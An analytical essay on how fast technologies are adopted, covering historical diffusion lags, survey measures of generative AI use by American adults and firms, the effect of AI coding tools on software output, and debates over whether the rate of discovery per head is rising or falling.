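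The year a technology was invented is a weak guide to how long its adoption will take. For a technology invented in 1973, the equation for all countries gives a lag of 14 years. That matches the average lags for mobile phones and personal computers, but electric cars, which the study also dates from 1973, took 37 years. For 4G, the equation gives 9.5 years, while the study's average is 2. In advanced economies, the year of invention accounts for only 20% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag.

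The post-1990 equation comes closest to the generative AI figure, but it soon gives absurd results, implying that an invention of 2099 would reach a typical country in about a week. The blog Technology Liberation Front (2009) quotes the writer Kevin Kelly as saying that if such a trend continued, by 2100 everyone alive would adopt a personal teleporter in the year it was introduced.

### What the recent figures leave out

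The post-1990 equation uses 90 estimates for three technologies: 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Only 12 of the estimates are for advanced economies. Another three were available but were left out, probably because a lag of zero or less has no logarithm. The average lags are 8 years for 2G, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G, so most of the fall happened between 3G and 4G.

Even that fall in measured lags may be partly due to statisticians starting to count sooner after each launch. The coverage data begin nine years after launch for 2G, six years after for 3G and three years after for 4G. For each network, the average estimated arrival date is within a year of the start of the data.

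Data on recent technologies also leave out the countries that will adopt them late. The figures for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so they cannot include a lag of more than 14 years. Suppose a technology reaches five countries after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years. The average lag is 15.4 years, but a researcher who collected the data 14 years after launch would find only the first three countries and an average of 5.7 years. The technology would seem to spread almost three times as fast as one from a century earlier with the same five lags.

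This is a serious problem for 4G, for which Fink and colleagues have usable estimates from only 32 of their 139 countries. The spread of 5G is even less complete. WIPO reports that 12% of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

But missing late adopters can't explain the whole trend. Mobile phones date from 1973, so there has been plenty of time for long lags to appear. They reached 90% of the countries with usable estimates within 19 years, whereas half of the countries with usable estimates for the telephone waited 54 years or more. Fink and colleagues also fitted their line to only the inventions from before 1990, using 1,147 estimates. The lag still fell by 0.9% a year across all countries and by 0.6% in advanced economies.

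The study's abstract describes recent technologies differently, with adoption lags falling from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the detailed results. The study's only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, whose lags of 7 and 2 years average about 5 when weighted by the number of countries. Weighted the same way, lags average about 55 years for inventions from before 1950 and about 17 for those since 1950. The 15-year figure may therefore describe everything invented since 1950. A forecaster who applied it to a new mobile network would be using about three times the lag in the data.

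### Faster spread within one country

US household figures seem to show the same acceleration. Tech Brew's *Tech adoption rates keep getting steeper* (2019) reports that the car took 74 years to spread from about 10% to 90% of homes, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19.

A different choice of products makes the trend much less clear. The Pietist Schoolman gives the time to spread from 10% to 50% of homes as 5 years for radio, which became popular in the 1920s, compared with 6 for the mobile phone, 7 for the internet and 11 for the computer. Dishwashers took 33 years, from 1963 to 1996. Caslon Analytics lists the time to reach 70% of homes as 10 years for black-and-white television and 20 for colour television.

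The video recorder was the fastest of all, going from 10% to 50% of homes in two years. But Synthesis' *diffusion of new technologies* (2011) dates the recorder's invention to 1952, 33 years before it reached 10% of homes. A forecaster who looked only at the two years of rapid growth would leave out most of the time it took to be adopted.

Charts of household products also tend to omit technologies that are spreading slowly now. A reader of the blog Statistical Modeling (2012) pointed out that nobody would think to plot a technology that so few people had. His example was home generation of renewable energy, whose adoption curve might one day look like the stove's.

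*New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996, measured the change more carefully by estimating each product's ceiling along with its speed. Diffusion time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980. Speed therefore grew by about 2% a year.

The trend disappeared once the analysis allowed for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale. So it can be explained without assuming that people became keener on new things. Households had more money, and later products differed from earlier ones. Falling prices may also have helped. Synthesis quotes an estimate that electricity and cars took about 70 years to fall to a tenth of their original price, while computers took 35.

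Diffusion times halved between 1946 and 1980, but given this finding, another 34 years would not halve them again without a similar change in incomes or products. If incomes stagnate, the study gives forecasters no reason to expect further acceleration.

### Reusing networks and devices

ChatGPT reached users quickly because they already had computers, phones and internet connections. Telephone companies, by contrast, had to run wires to each home, and according to the World Economic Forum (2018), the last connections were the hardest and most expensive. American homes did not reach 80% landline adoption until the 1960s.

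The comparison includes the years spent building the telephone network but not the years spent building the internet, which weakens it as evidence that societies have become quicker at building things. The short lag is still real, because the next online service can use the same cables and phones, so its users will be able to start sooner. WIPO attributes the speed of generative AI's adoption to infrastructure that was already in place.

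Older technologies may have benefited in the same way. In the data of Fink and colleagues, the average adoption lag was 66 years for steelmaking, dated to 1855, 48 years for electric arc furnaces (1907), and 14 years for oxygen furnaces (1950). A country that already made steel had much of the equipment and many of the skills needed for a better furnace. Lags in the long-run data may therefore have shortened partly because later inventions added to earlier ones.

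Existing infrastructure speeds adoption only if the new technology can use it. Electric cars could drive on the roads built for petrol cars, but they needed better batteries and places to charge. Their average lag was 37 years, only 2 years shorter than for petrol cars, which came 88 years earlier. Solar power took 56 years, longer than electricity did.

WIPO also reprints International Energy Agency figures on how long energy technologies took to go from prototype to 1% of the market in the first country to reach that share.

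| Technology | Country | Prototype to market | Market to 1% share | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED lights | United Kingdom | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Nuclear power | France | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Electric car batteries | Norway | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Solar power | Germany | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| Direct reduced iron | United States | 62 | 8 | 70 |

LED lights, which can often go into existing fittings, were the fastest. Direct reduced iron, made from ore without melting it, was the slowest and needs a large industrial plant. Most of these technologies took longer to reach the market than to get from there to 1%, so faster uptake by customers would have saved only part of the time.

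Regulation can have a similar effect. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to approval. Once American farmers could plant genetically modified cotton, it covered 80% of US cotton land in roughly ten years. A forecaster who correctly predicted that farmers would be enthusiastic but ignored the approval process could still be more than a decade too early.

### How much to shorten a lag

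The largest reduction in arrival lag is for services that run on devices and networks people already have. Zero to two years is reasonable for these, compared with a median of 36 years for all 31 technologies. The lag should be longer for countries where connections are poor or expensive. The reduction applies only to arrival, because none of these figures is evidence that firms now reorganise their work any faster.

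Digital devices and networks that need some new equipment should get a smaller reduction in their estimated lag. The internet, personal computers, mobile phones, 2G and 3G had average lags of 6 to 14 years, a sensible range for similar technologies. These lags already include any acceleration up to that time. Taking off another 1.1% for every year since those technologies were invented would be justified only if the trend continued unchanged.

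For household appliances, halving diffusion times from the 1940s is reasonable and gives about 7 years for a typical electrical product. A further cut needs a specific reason, such as higher incomes or a price that falls faster than the prices of the earlier products did. Products that require building work may take much longer to spread.

Energy systems, vehicles and heavy equipment warrant little or no reduction. The safest approach is to replace nineteenth-century cases with recent ones, such as wind power, electric cars and solar power. If a forecaster still wants to allow for a trend, the pre-1990 rate for advanced economies, 0.567% a year, gives the following reduction over the fifty years since the 1970s:

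**1 − e^(−0.00567 × 50) ≈ 25%**

For a technology similar to wind power, a 25% reduction would shorten the lag from 23 years to about 17. Electric cars and solar power show no clear sign of faster adoption, so 25% is better treated as the upper limit than as the central estimate.

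## Reading the adoption figures for generative AI

*Generative AI* is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Its best-known example, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Figures available in 2026 showed that a quarter of American firms used AI, half of American adults used chatbots, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide business survey worked for organisations that used AI regularly. The figures differ because researchers asked different people and counted different things as use. A forecaster who joins two of them into one curve may mistake a difference between the surveys for rapid growth.

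### How many people use it

In September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. The figure covers only that product, and it counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with it all day. A survey is needed to find what share of a population uses generative AI.

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter for *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. They ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and then ask about use outside work. People without jobs get one general question. Anyone who answers yes to any of these questions counts as a user, however rarely they use it. By this definition, 44.6% used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption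 Tracker*, which reports the same survey, gives 60.8% for August 2026.

Use at work has been less steady. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that it rose from 33% of workers in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, but the tracker shows 40.5% in August 2026. With about 3,500 workers in each survey, chance alone would usually move the difference between two quarters by a point or so. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 4.5 points. Either some workers stopped using generative AI at work or the August respondents differed in some way, and it will take another survey or two to find out which.

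Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a lower figure than Bick and colleagues, mostly because Pew includes older people. In its survey of 17 to 23 February 2026, 49% of all adults said they ever used chatbots, but only 23% of those aged 65 and over did. If that group makes up about 23% of adults, the share among younger adults is:

**(49% − 0.23 × 23%) / 0.77 ≈ 57%**

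Bick and colleagues found 57.9% in the same quarter, so the two surveys agree once they cover the same ages.

Another survey is harder to reconcile with them. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,030 adults Edison Research surveyed in mid-May had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52% in February. Weekly use among all adults should not exceed use at any frequency among people under 65. Perhaps "AI platform" covers more than generative AI. A forecaster who combined Pew's 49% for February with Edison's 65% for May would get a growth rate that neither organisation measured.

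Pew's own trend has a smaller flaw. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one. The reported rise from a third of adults to a half is therefore based on answers to two slightly different questions.

The people who don't use chatbots offer some evidence about the ceiling. In Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, 16% were somewhat likely to and 5% were very or extremely likely to. If everyone in the last two groups started and nobody stopped, use in early 2027 would be:

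**49% + 51% × (16% + 5%) ≈ 60%**

Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, while not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29%, so lessons alone would not persuade most non-users to start. They were judging the chatbots of February 2026, so their answers are a fair guide to adoption over the next year but not to its final ceiling, which could rise if chatbots improve.

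### How much they use it

The surveys by Bick and colleagues also cover hours. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 4.1% of all work hours in 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of hours they said it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, which is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The tracker's figures for August 2026 are 5.3% of hours used and 2.1% saved. Workers estimated the savings themselves, without observing how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

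Dividing the hours by the number of users gives the intensity of use. If users work about as many hours as other people, then in the second quarter of 2026 they used it for:

**6.3% / 45% = 14% of their working time**

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 12%, so most of the extra hours came from new users rather than from heavier use by each user.

Few people use generative AI every day. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily.

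For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 about the tasks they use generative AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a database sponsored by the US Labor Department, and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. They describe the pattern they found as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it was above half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it was not above 70% for any task.

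Generative AI's capabilities only partly explain who uses it. Medical secretaries work with text all day, and based on a common measure of which jobs AI could help with, 61% of them would be expected to use it, but only 16.8% do. Their jobs involve sensitive records, and strict privacy rules can delay adoption. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about double the prediction. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This suggests that people will use it for more tasks as they gain experience, although keen users may simply have started earlier.

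### How many firms use it

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. It contacts 200,000 businesses at a time from a sample of 1.2 million, so it reaches each one about every 12 weeks. Roughly 20,000 responded to each survey at the end of 2025. Since November 2025, the bureau has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks. The question covers all kinds of AI, including machine learning that predates ChatGPT. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates the results, puts the share answering yes at 17.3% for 3 to 16 November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026.

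The share of firms using AI gives a corner shop the same weight as a carmaker. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of the workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with 5 employees each and one factory with 155, and the only AI users are 60 people at the factory. Adoption in the town is then 10% measured by firms, 78% measured by workers whose employer uses AI, and 30% measured by workers who use it themselves.

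Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares surveys that differ in this way. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed business executives and weighted their answers by employment. It found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI, and 54% at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Allen thinks these results differ from the Census figure of 18% mainly because the surveys use different units and samples.

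Weighting probably explains less of the gap than that suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a special set of Census questions from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighting by employment raised the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. For the other 46, Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that businesses answering the Census Bureau may think "use" means only substantial use, as it did in earlier versions of the question.

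Three other sources use more selective groups or looser definitions. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that paid for an AI product. Its data apparently come from the records of Ramp, a payment card provider whose customers are not a random sample of firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, which measures regular use in at least one part of the organisation.

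| Source | What the figure measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms using AI in any function | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The Census measure, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| St. Louis Fed | Businesses that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | over 50% |
| Allen, from the Atlanta survey | US workers whose firm uses AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
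| The Tribune | Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme using AI | Aug 2026 | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents worldwide whose organisation uses AI regularly | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe in AI adoption, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead.

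### The break in the Census series

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write an advertisement could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. EIG, a research organisation, reports that the share of firms answering yes to the old question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, and when it resumed with the new question, the figure was 17.3%.

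Joining the two series gives growth of 73% in about two months. At that pace, every firm in the country would have been using AI by the end of May 2026.

A rough calculation separates real growth from the change of wording. Allen reports that the old series had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025. Two more months at that rate would have brought it to:

**10% × 1.68^(2/12) ≈ 10.9%**

So about 6.4 of the 7.3 points probably came from the new question. It is safer to calculate growth separately on each side of the break than to multiply all the old figures by 17.3/10.9, or 1.6. A factor that is right for the whole economy would be wrong for most industries, since the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where AI in the office had not counted as AI in production. Nobody knows whether the factor would have been the same in 2023.

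The series broke again a year later. From 19 October 2026, the bureau asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). An executive order had required the new term. The first two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, after 24.6% on the old wording. The figure often moves that much between surveys (in early 2026 it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% and then recovered), so the initial drop is not evidence that firms were giving up AI.

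### What the Census growth rate can forecast

Averaging six surveys smooths out some of this movement and covers one full round of the sample. The first six under the "any business function" question average 17.85% and centre on 21 December 2025. The last six average 23.27% and centre on 30 August 2026, 252 days later. The implied growth is:

**(23.27 / 17.85)^(365/252) − 1 ≈ 47% a year**

The estimated growth rate depends on which readings are used. Two rounded figures, 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, give 35% a year. Growth also seems to have sped up. Adoption rose from 17.3% in November to 19.5% in early May, a rate of 30% a year, and then to 24.6% in early October, a rate of 73% a year, though both rates depend on single surveys.

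The table extends the averages at a constant rate of 47% a year and along two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100% and 40% of firms.

| Assumption | August 2027 | August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 47% a year | 34% | 108% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 33% | 68% |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 30% | 39% |

The choice of growth assumption hardly affects a forecast for one year ahead, and adoption by about a third of firms is a reasonable forecast if growth holds up. The choice strongly affects a forecast for 2030, by which time constant growth is impossible. The diffusion time is 9.1 years with the higher ceiling and 5.6 years with the lower one, and less than a year of comparable data is too little to determine which ceiling is right.

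Firms' own plans are a useful check over a few months. In the special Census questions, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Adoption averaged 21.1% across the six surveys from May to July 2026. Allen found a similar match in 2025, when about 9% of firms had planned to be using AI by mid-year and about that many were.

These curves can't predict how heavily firms will use AI, because a firm where one person tried a chatbot last week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

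### From use to results

McKinsey tried to measure the depth of adoption with an online survey, which 1,719 people answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that they came from 97 nations and that 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, so large companies have far more weight than in the Census count.

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from these large organisations said they were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task themselves. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. However, the share of all respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI was roughly flat, at 37% compared with 39% in the edition by Singla, Sukharevsky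 and colleagues (2025). In a sample of this size, that difference could be chance. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant.

Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Both answers could be accurate if the time people save doesn't raise their company's earnings. Both are also opinions, since a manager who says AI raised earnings has to guess what earnings would have been without it. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, did not check their accounts. Its adoption figures are also hard to compare across years, because it has changed its definition of AI use several times since 2017.

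Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used activity records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's data to see when each developer first used an AI coding tool, then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Developers with no recorded AI use in the same year would have made a poor comparison group because many were probably using AI tools privately.

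The table gives estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
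| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in coding activity is the figure for commits, and by the time software reaches release only 30% is left. Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by the human work at each stage. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage that depends equally on both, this gives:

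**Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

*A* is the work arriving from AI, *H* is the human effort and *Y* is the stage's output, all equal to 1 at the start. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises to 1.24. If *A* becomes infinite, *Y* reaches only 1.26. Equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but the conclusion holds without it. When the elasticity is this low, unlimited code gives a limited gain until people change how they review and release it.

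The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces began to rise in mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find them.

Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and might do so just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, and they can judge quality only indirectly. They cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and others in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, although other studies of AI agents found gains of 35 to 40%. Generative AI is most advanced in software, so its effects could be smaller in other fields.

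Flat earnings at the companies McKinsey surveyed would fit a J-curve, in which firms spend time on new procedures before the gains show up. They would also fit a technology whose benefits are small or go mostly to customers. Forecasters can tell these explanations apart only later, by checking whether the firms that reorganised earliest pull ahead.

### The fastest technology and an ordinary one

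Generative AI's record for fast adoption depends on the start date chosen. WIPO counts from ChatGPT's release, but Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind most language models, in June 2017. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model that could already write fluent text.

| Start | Users in virtually every country | Half of Americans aged 18–64 | 45% of US workers |
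|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | 5.5 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | days | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

Measured from 2017, generative AI took about as long to reach the world's countries as the internet, which has an average adoption lag of six years. Even this comparison overstates how quickly generative AI was adopted, because its lag is measured only up to the first users.

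The start date matters just as much when comparing generative AI with the personal computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on those that a US government survey once asked about computers and the internet. Their tracker shows generative AI reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. If 3.5 years is a third, PCs took between ten and eleven years, which fits a count from IBM's first PC in 1981. Fink and colleagues instead date the PC from its invention in 1973. If generative AI is also counted from its earlier invention date, 2017, the PC took about 18 years and generative AI 9, so generative AI was still adopted twice as fast. Moving only generative AI's start date back would make the two look almost equally fast.

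Generative AI also spread faster than the internet, counting from when each became available to the public. Half of American homes had internet access in 2001, 12 years after companies began selling it, while half of working-age adults used generative AI within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release. One figure counts homes and the other counts adults, but the gap is too large for that to explain. ChatGPT's users already had computers and internet connections, and they could try it for free.

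Generative AI is among the fastest technologies on record in reaching the point where most people have tried it, but firms have so far rebuilt their work around it at much the same pace as with other technologies. Four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of American firms use AI at all, and in most tasks only a minority of workers use it. Electric motors also supplied about a quarter of factory horsepower in 1909, a decade before the surge in productivity. The two figures match only by coincidence, since one is a share of horsepower and the other a share of firms, so the match is no basis for predicting when AI might produce a surge.

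## Counting discoveries per head

For a technology that nobody has built yet, a forecaster first has to estimate when it will become feasible. Many forecasters expect an earlier date because they think discovery is speeding up. They usually cite a list of history's great breakthroughs, in which the gaps get shorter towards the present.

### Milestones that come closer together

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists of major events since the Big Bang, from sources such as the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the years until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows, so his measure of complexity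 is just the rate at which milestones arrive.

Kurzweil drew on Modis's data to plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the best fit to Kurzweil's series is a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029. Alexander Panov had reached similar conclusions in 2003 using a list of events from entirely different sources.

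Two separate lists can still share a bias. Suppose inventions arrive at a steady pace, but people remember fewer of the old ones, so a compiler lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps shrink from 500 to 250 to 125 years, which looks like acceleration.

Sagan's list has the opposite problem. He squeezed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second represents about 475 years. His last eleven entries, from 4,800 years ago to the present, are all 400 or 500 years apart, so they show no acceleration. Modis thinks Sagan was reporting what happened in each second of the calendar. The other lists neglected the twentieth century, so Modis added one of his own. The recent end of his curve, which matters most for a forecast, therefore depends heavily on his own choices.

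Modis doesn't expect the acceleration to continue. A bell-shaped curve fitted his data better than an exponential one, and it put the fastest change at around 1990. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years later, he noted that the exponential curve had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The bell curve put the next one at around 2033. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts artificial intelligence as a milestone in 2023, and his new curve peaks between the internet milestone in 1995 and the one in 2023. In both papers the peak falls at the end of the data, so he is predicting a decline he has not yet observed.

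### Two breakthroughs per century per billion people

The blog post *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) offers a simpler explanation of Kurzweil's chart: more people make more discoveries. It converts the gaps between Modis's milestones into rates and compares them with world population over the last two thousand years. The rates and population rose together, so the rate per head stayed roughly constant.

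The table repeats the calculation with the dates from Modis's own list of 2002. The populations are rounded historical estimates for the middle of each period. For the last row, the calculation is:

**(100 / 45) / 3.8 ≈ 0.6 milestones per century per billion people**

| Period | Gap, years | Milestones per century | Population, billions | Per century per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity (year 0) to gunpowder (1325) | 1,325 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
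| Gunpowder to Renaissance (1500) | 175 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Renaissance to industrial revolution (1775) | 275 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics (1900) | 125 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor (1950) | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet (1995) | 45 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The milestone rate rises about 29-fold from the first row to the last, but the rate per head shows no clear trend. It averages about 0.7, below the post's figure of two, which came from Modis's combined set of dates.

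With so few milestones, a single entry can change the apparent trend. If Modis had left out gunpowder, the first two rows would merge into one with a rate of 0.3, and the rates would appear to rise modestly. His 2026 list, starting from the invention of zero in about 585, gives rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The pattern is roughly the same, but it is not independent support because Modis chose the events in both lists.

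The post predicts that slower population growth will slow the rate of breakthroughs. But if the rate per head is constant, breakthroughs will keep becoming more frequent while the population grows, though more gradually, and will become rarer only if it shrinks. At two per century per billion people, the world should have had about three new milestones since 2006. At 0.7, it should have had one, which matches Modis's single entry for artificial intelligence. That match doesn't rule out the higher rate, because if milestones arrive at random, an average of three still produces one or none about 20% of the time.

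Modis now links milestones to population too, but to its growth rather than its size. By his estimate, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve follows that increase with a lag of about 23 to 25 years. On this view, milestones become rarer even while the population is still growing. Both arguments rest on curves that rise together, which can't show that population caused the discoveries.

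### Huebner's falling rate

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a much longer list. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bunch and Hellemans, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted to the results is:

**r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × e^(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)**

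Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* the population in billions and *t* the year. With a constant population, the formula would give an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth makes the curve taller and narrower and moves its peak to 1873.

With Huebner's population figures, the curve gives about 16 events per billion people in 1900 and 6 in 2000. Multiplying by population gives a world total of about 26 events in 1900 and 36 in 2000. The rate per head fell by 62% over the century while the total rose by 42%.

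Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further advances would cost too much. He defined the limit as the total number of events that his curve would ever produce. By this measure, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. But any such bell curve has a finite total, so his choice of curve guaranteed a limit. If the rate per head levelled off at five events per billion, there would be no limit. Huebner also suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

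Nobody can observe whether the world reached 90% of the limit in 2018, but the forecast does imply a number of events. If 7,198 events make up about 85% of the total, the next five percentage points are:

**7,198 × 5 / 85 ≈ 420 events from 2004 to 2018, or 30 a year**

A new edition of the same book, with the same standard for including events, could test this forecast. A count well above 30 a year would be evidence against it. A lower count would be harder to interpret, because the compilers might not yet recognise which recent inventions were important.

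### Objections to the decline

*Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) considers the argument that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate of invention per head can fall without anyone becoming less inventive. Suppose a billion people in rich countries produce ten inventions a year, and a billion in poor countries, without laboratories or schooling, produce none. The worldwide rate is five inventions a year per billion people. If the population of the poor countries grows to four billion and nothing else changes, the rate falls to two.

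Huebner partly avoided this problem by also counting patents granted to US residents and dividing by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) puts the peak in 1915 and reports that the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. John Smart, who ran a foundation that studied accelerating change, objected that newer figures had reached 95% of the peak. *Patenting Prosperity* (Brookings, 2016) then described the patenting rate of American inventors as the highest since the industrial revolution. The patent rate has therefore not kept falling as the bell curve predicted it would.

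The recovery doesn't prove greater inventiveness either, because patent counts often change with the law and the patent office's resources. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) tries to identify important patents by comparing the texts of more than nine million. It scores a patent highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and counts the top 5% as breakthroughs. These came in three waves: the mid to late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the years after 1980. The counts aren't divided by population, but three waves are hard to reconcile with one peak and a long decline. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents per unit of research input have also risen at American firms.

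Huebner's event count has better support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 comparison by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This agreement makes it less likely that the decline comes from the peculiarities of one book, although historians who rely on the same standard works could share biases.

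### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the periods covered. The milestone rate looks flat over two thousand years, but in the table it falls from 1.0 in the first half of the twentieth century to 0.6 in the second. Huebner's curve also falls, by about 29% between the middle years of those periods. The two counts differ more over the earlier centuries. Between 1500 and 1873, Huebner's rate rises more than fourfold, while the milestone rate hardly changes.

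The count also depends on how much each item covers. Modis treats electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane as parts of one milestone, while Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argues that such entries inflate the recent count, so the real decline is steeper. Smart counters that lists miss improvements inside familiar products. A Toyota Prius and a Model T are both cars, but the technology under the bonnet is very different.

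Counting scientific papers is equally unreliable. Physics World reports on a study in which the number of publications grew exponentially while scientific knowledge, measured from citation networks, grew only linearly.

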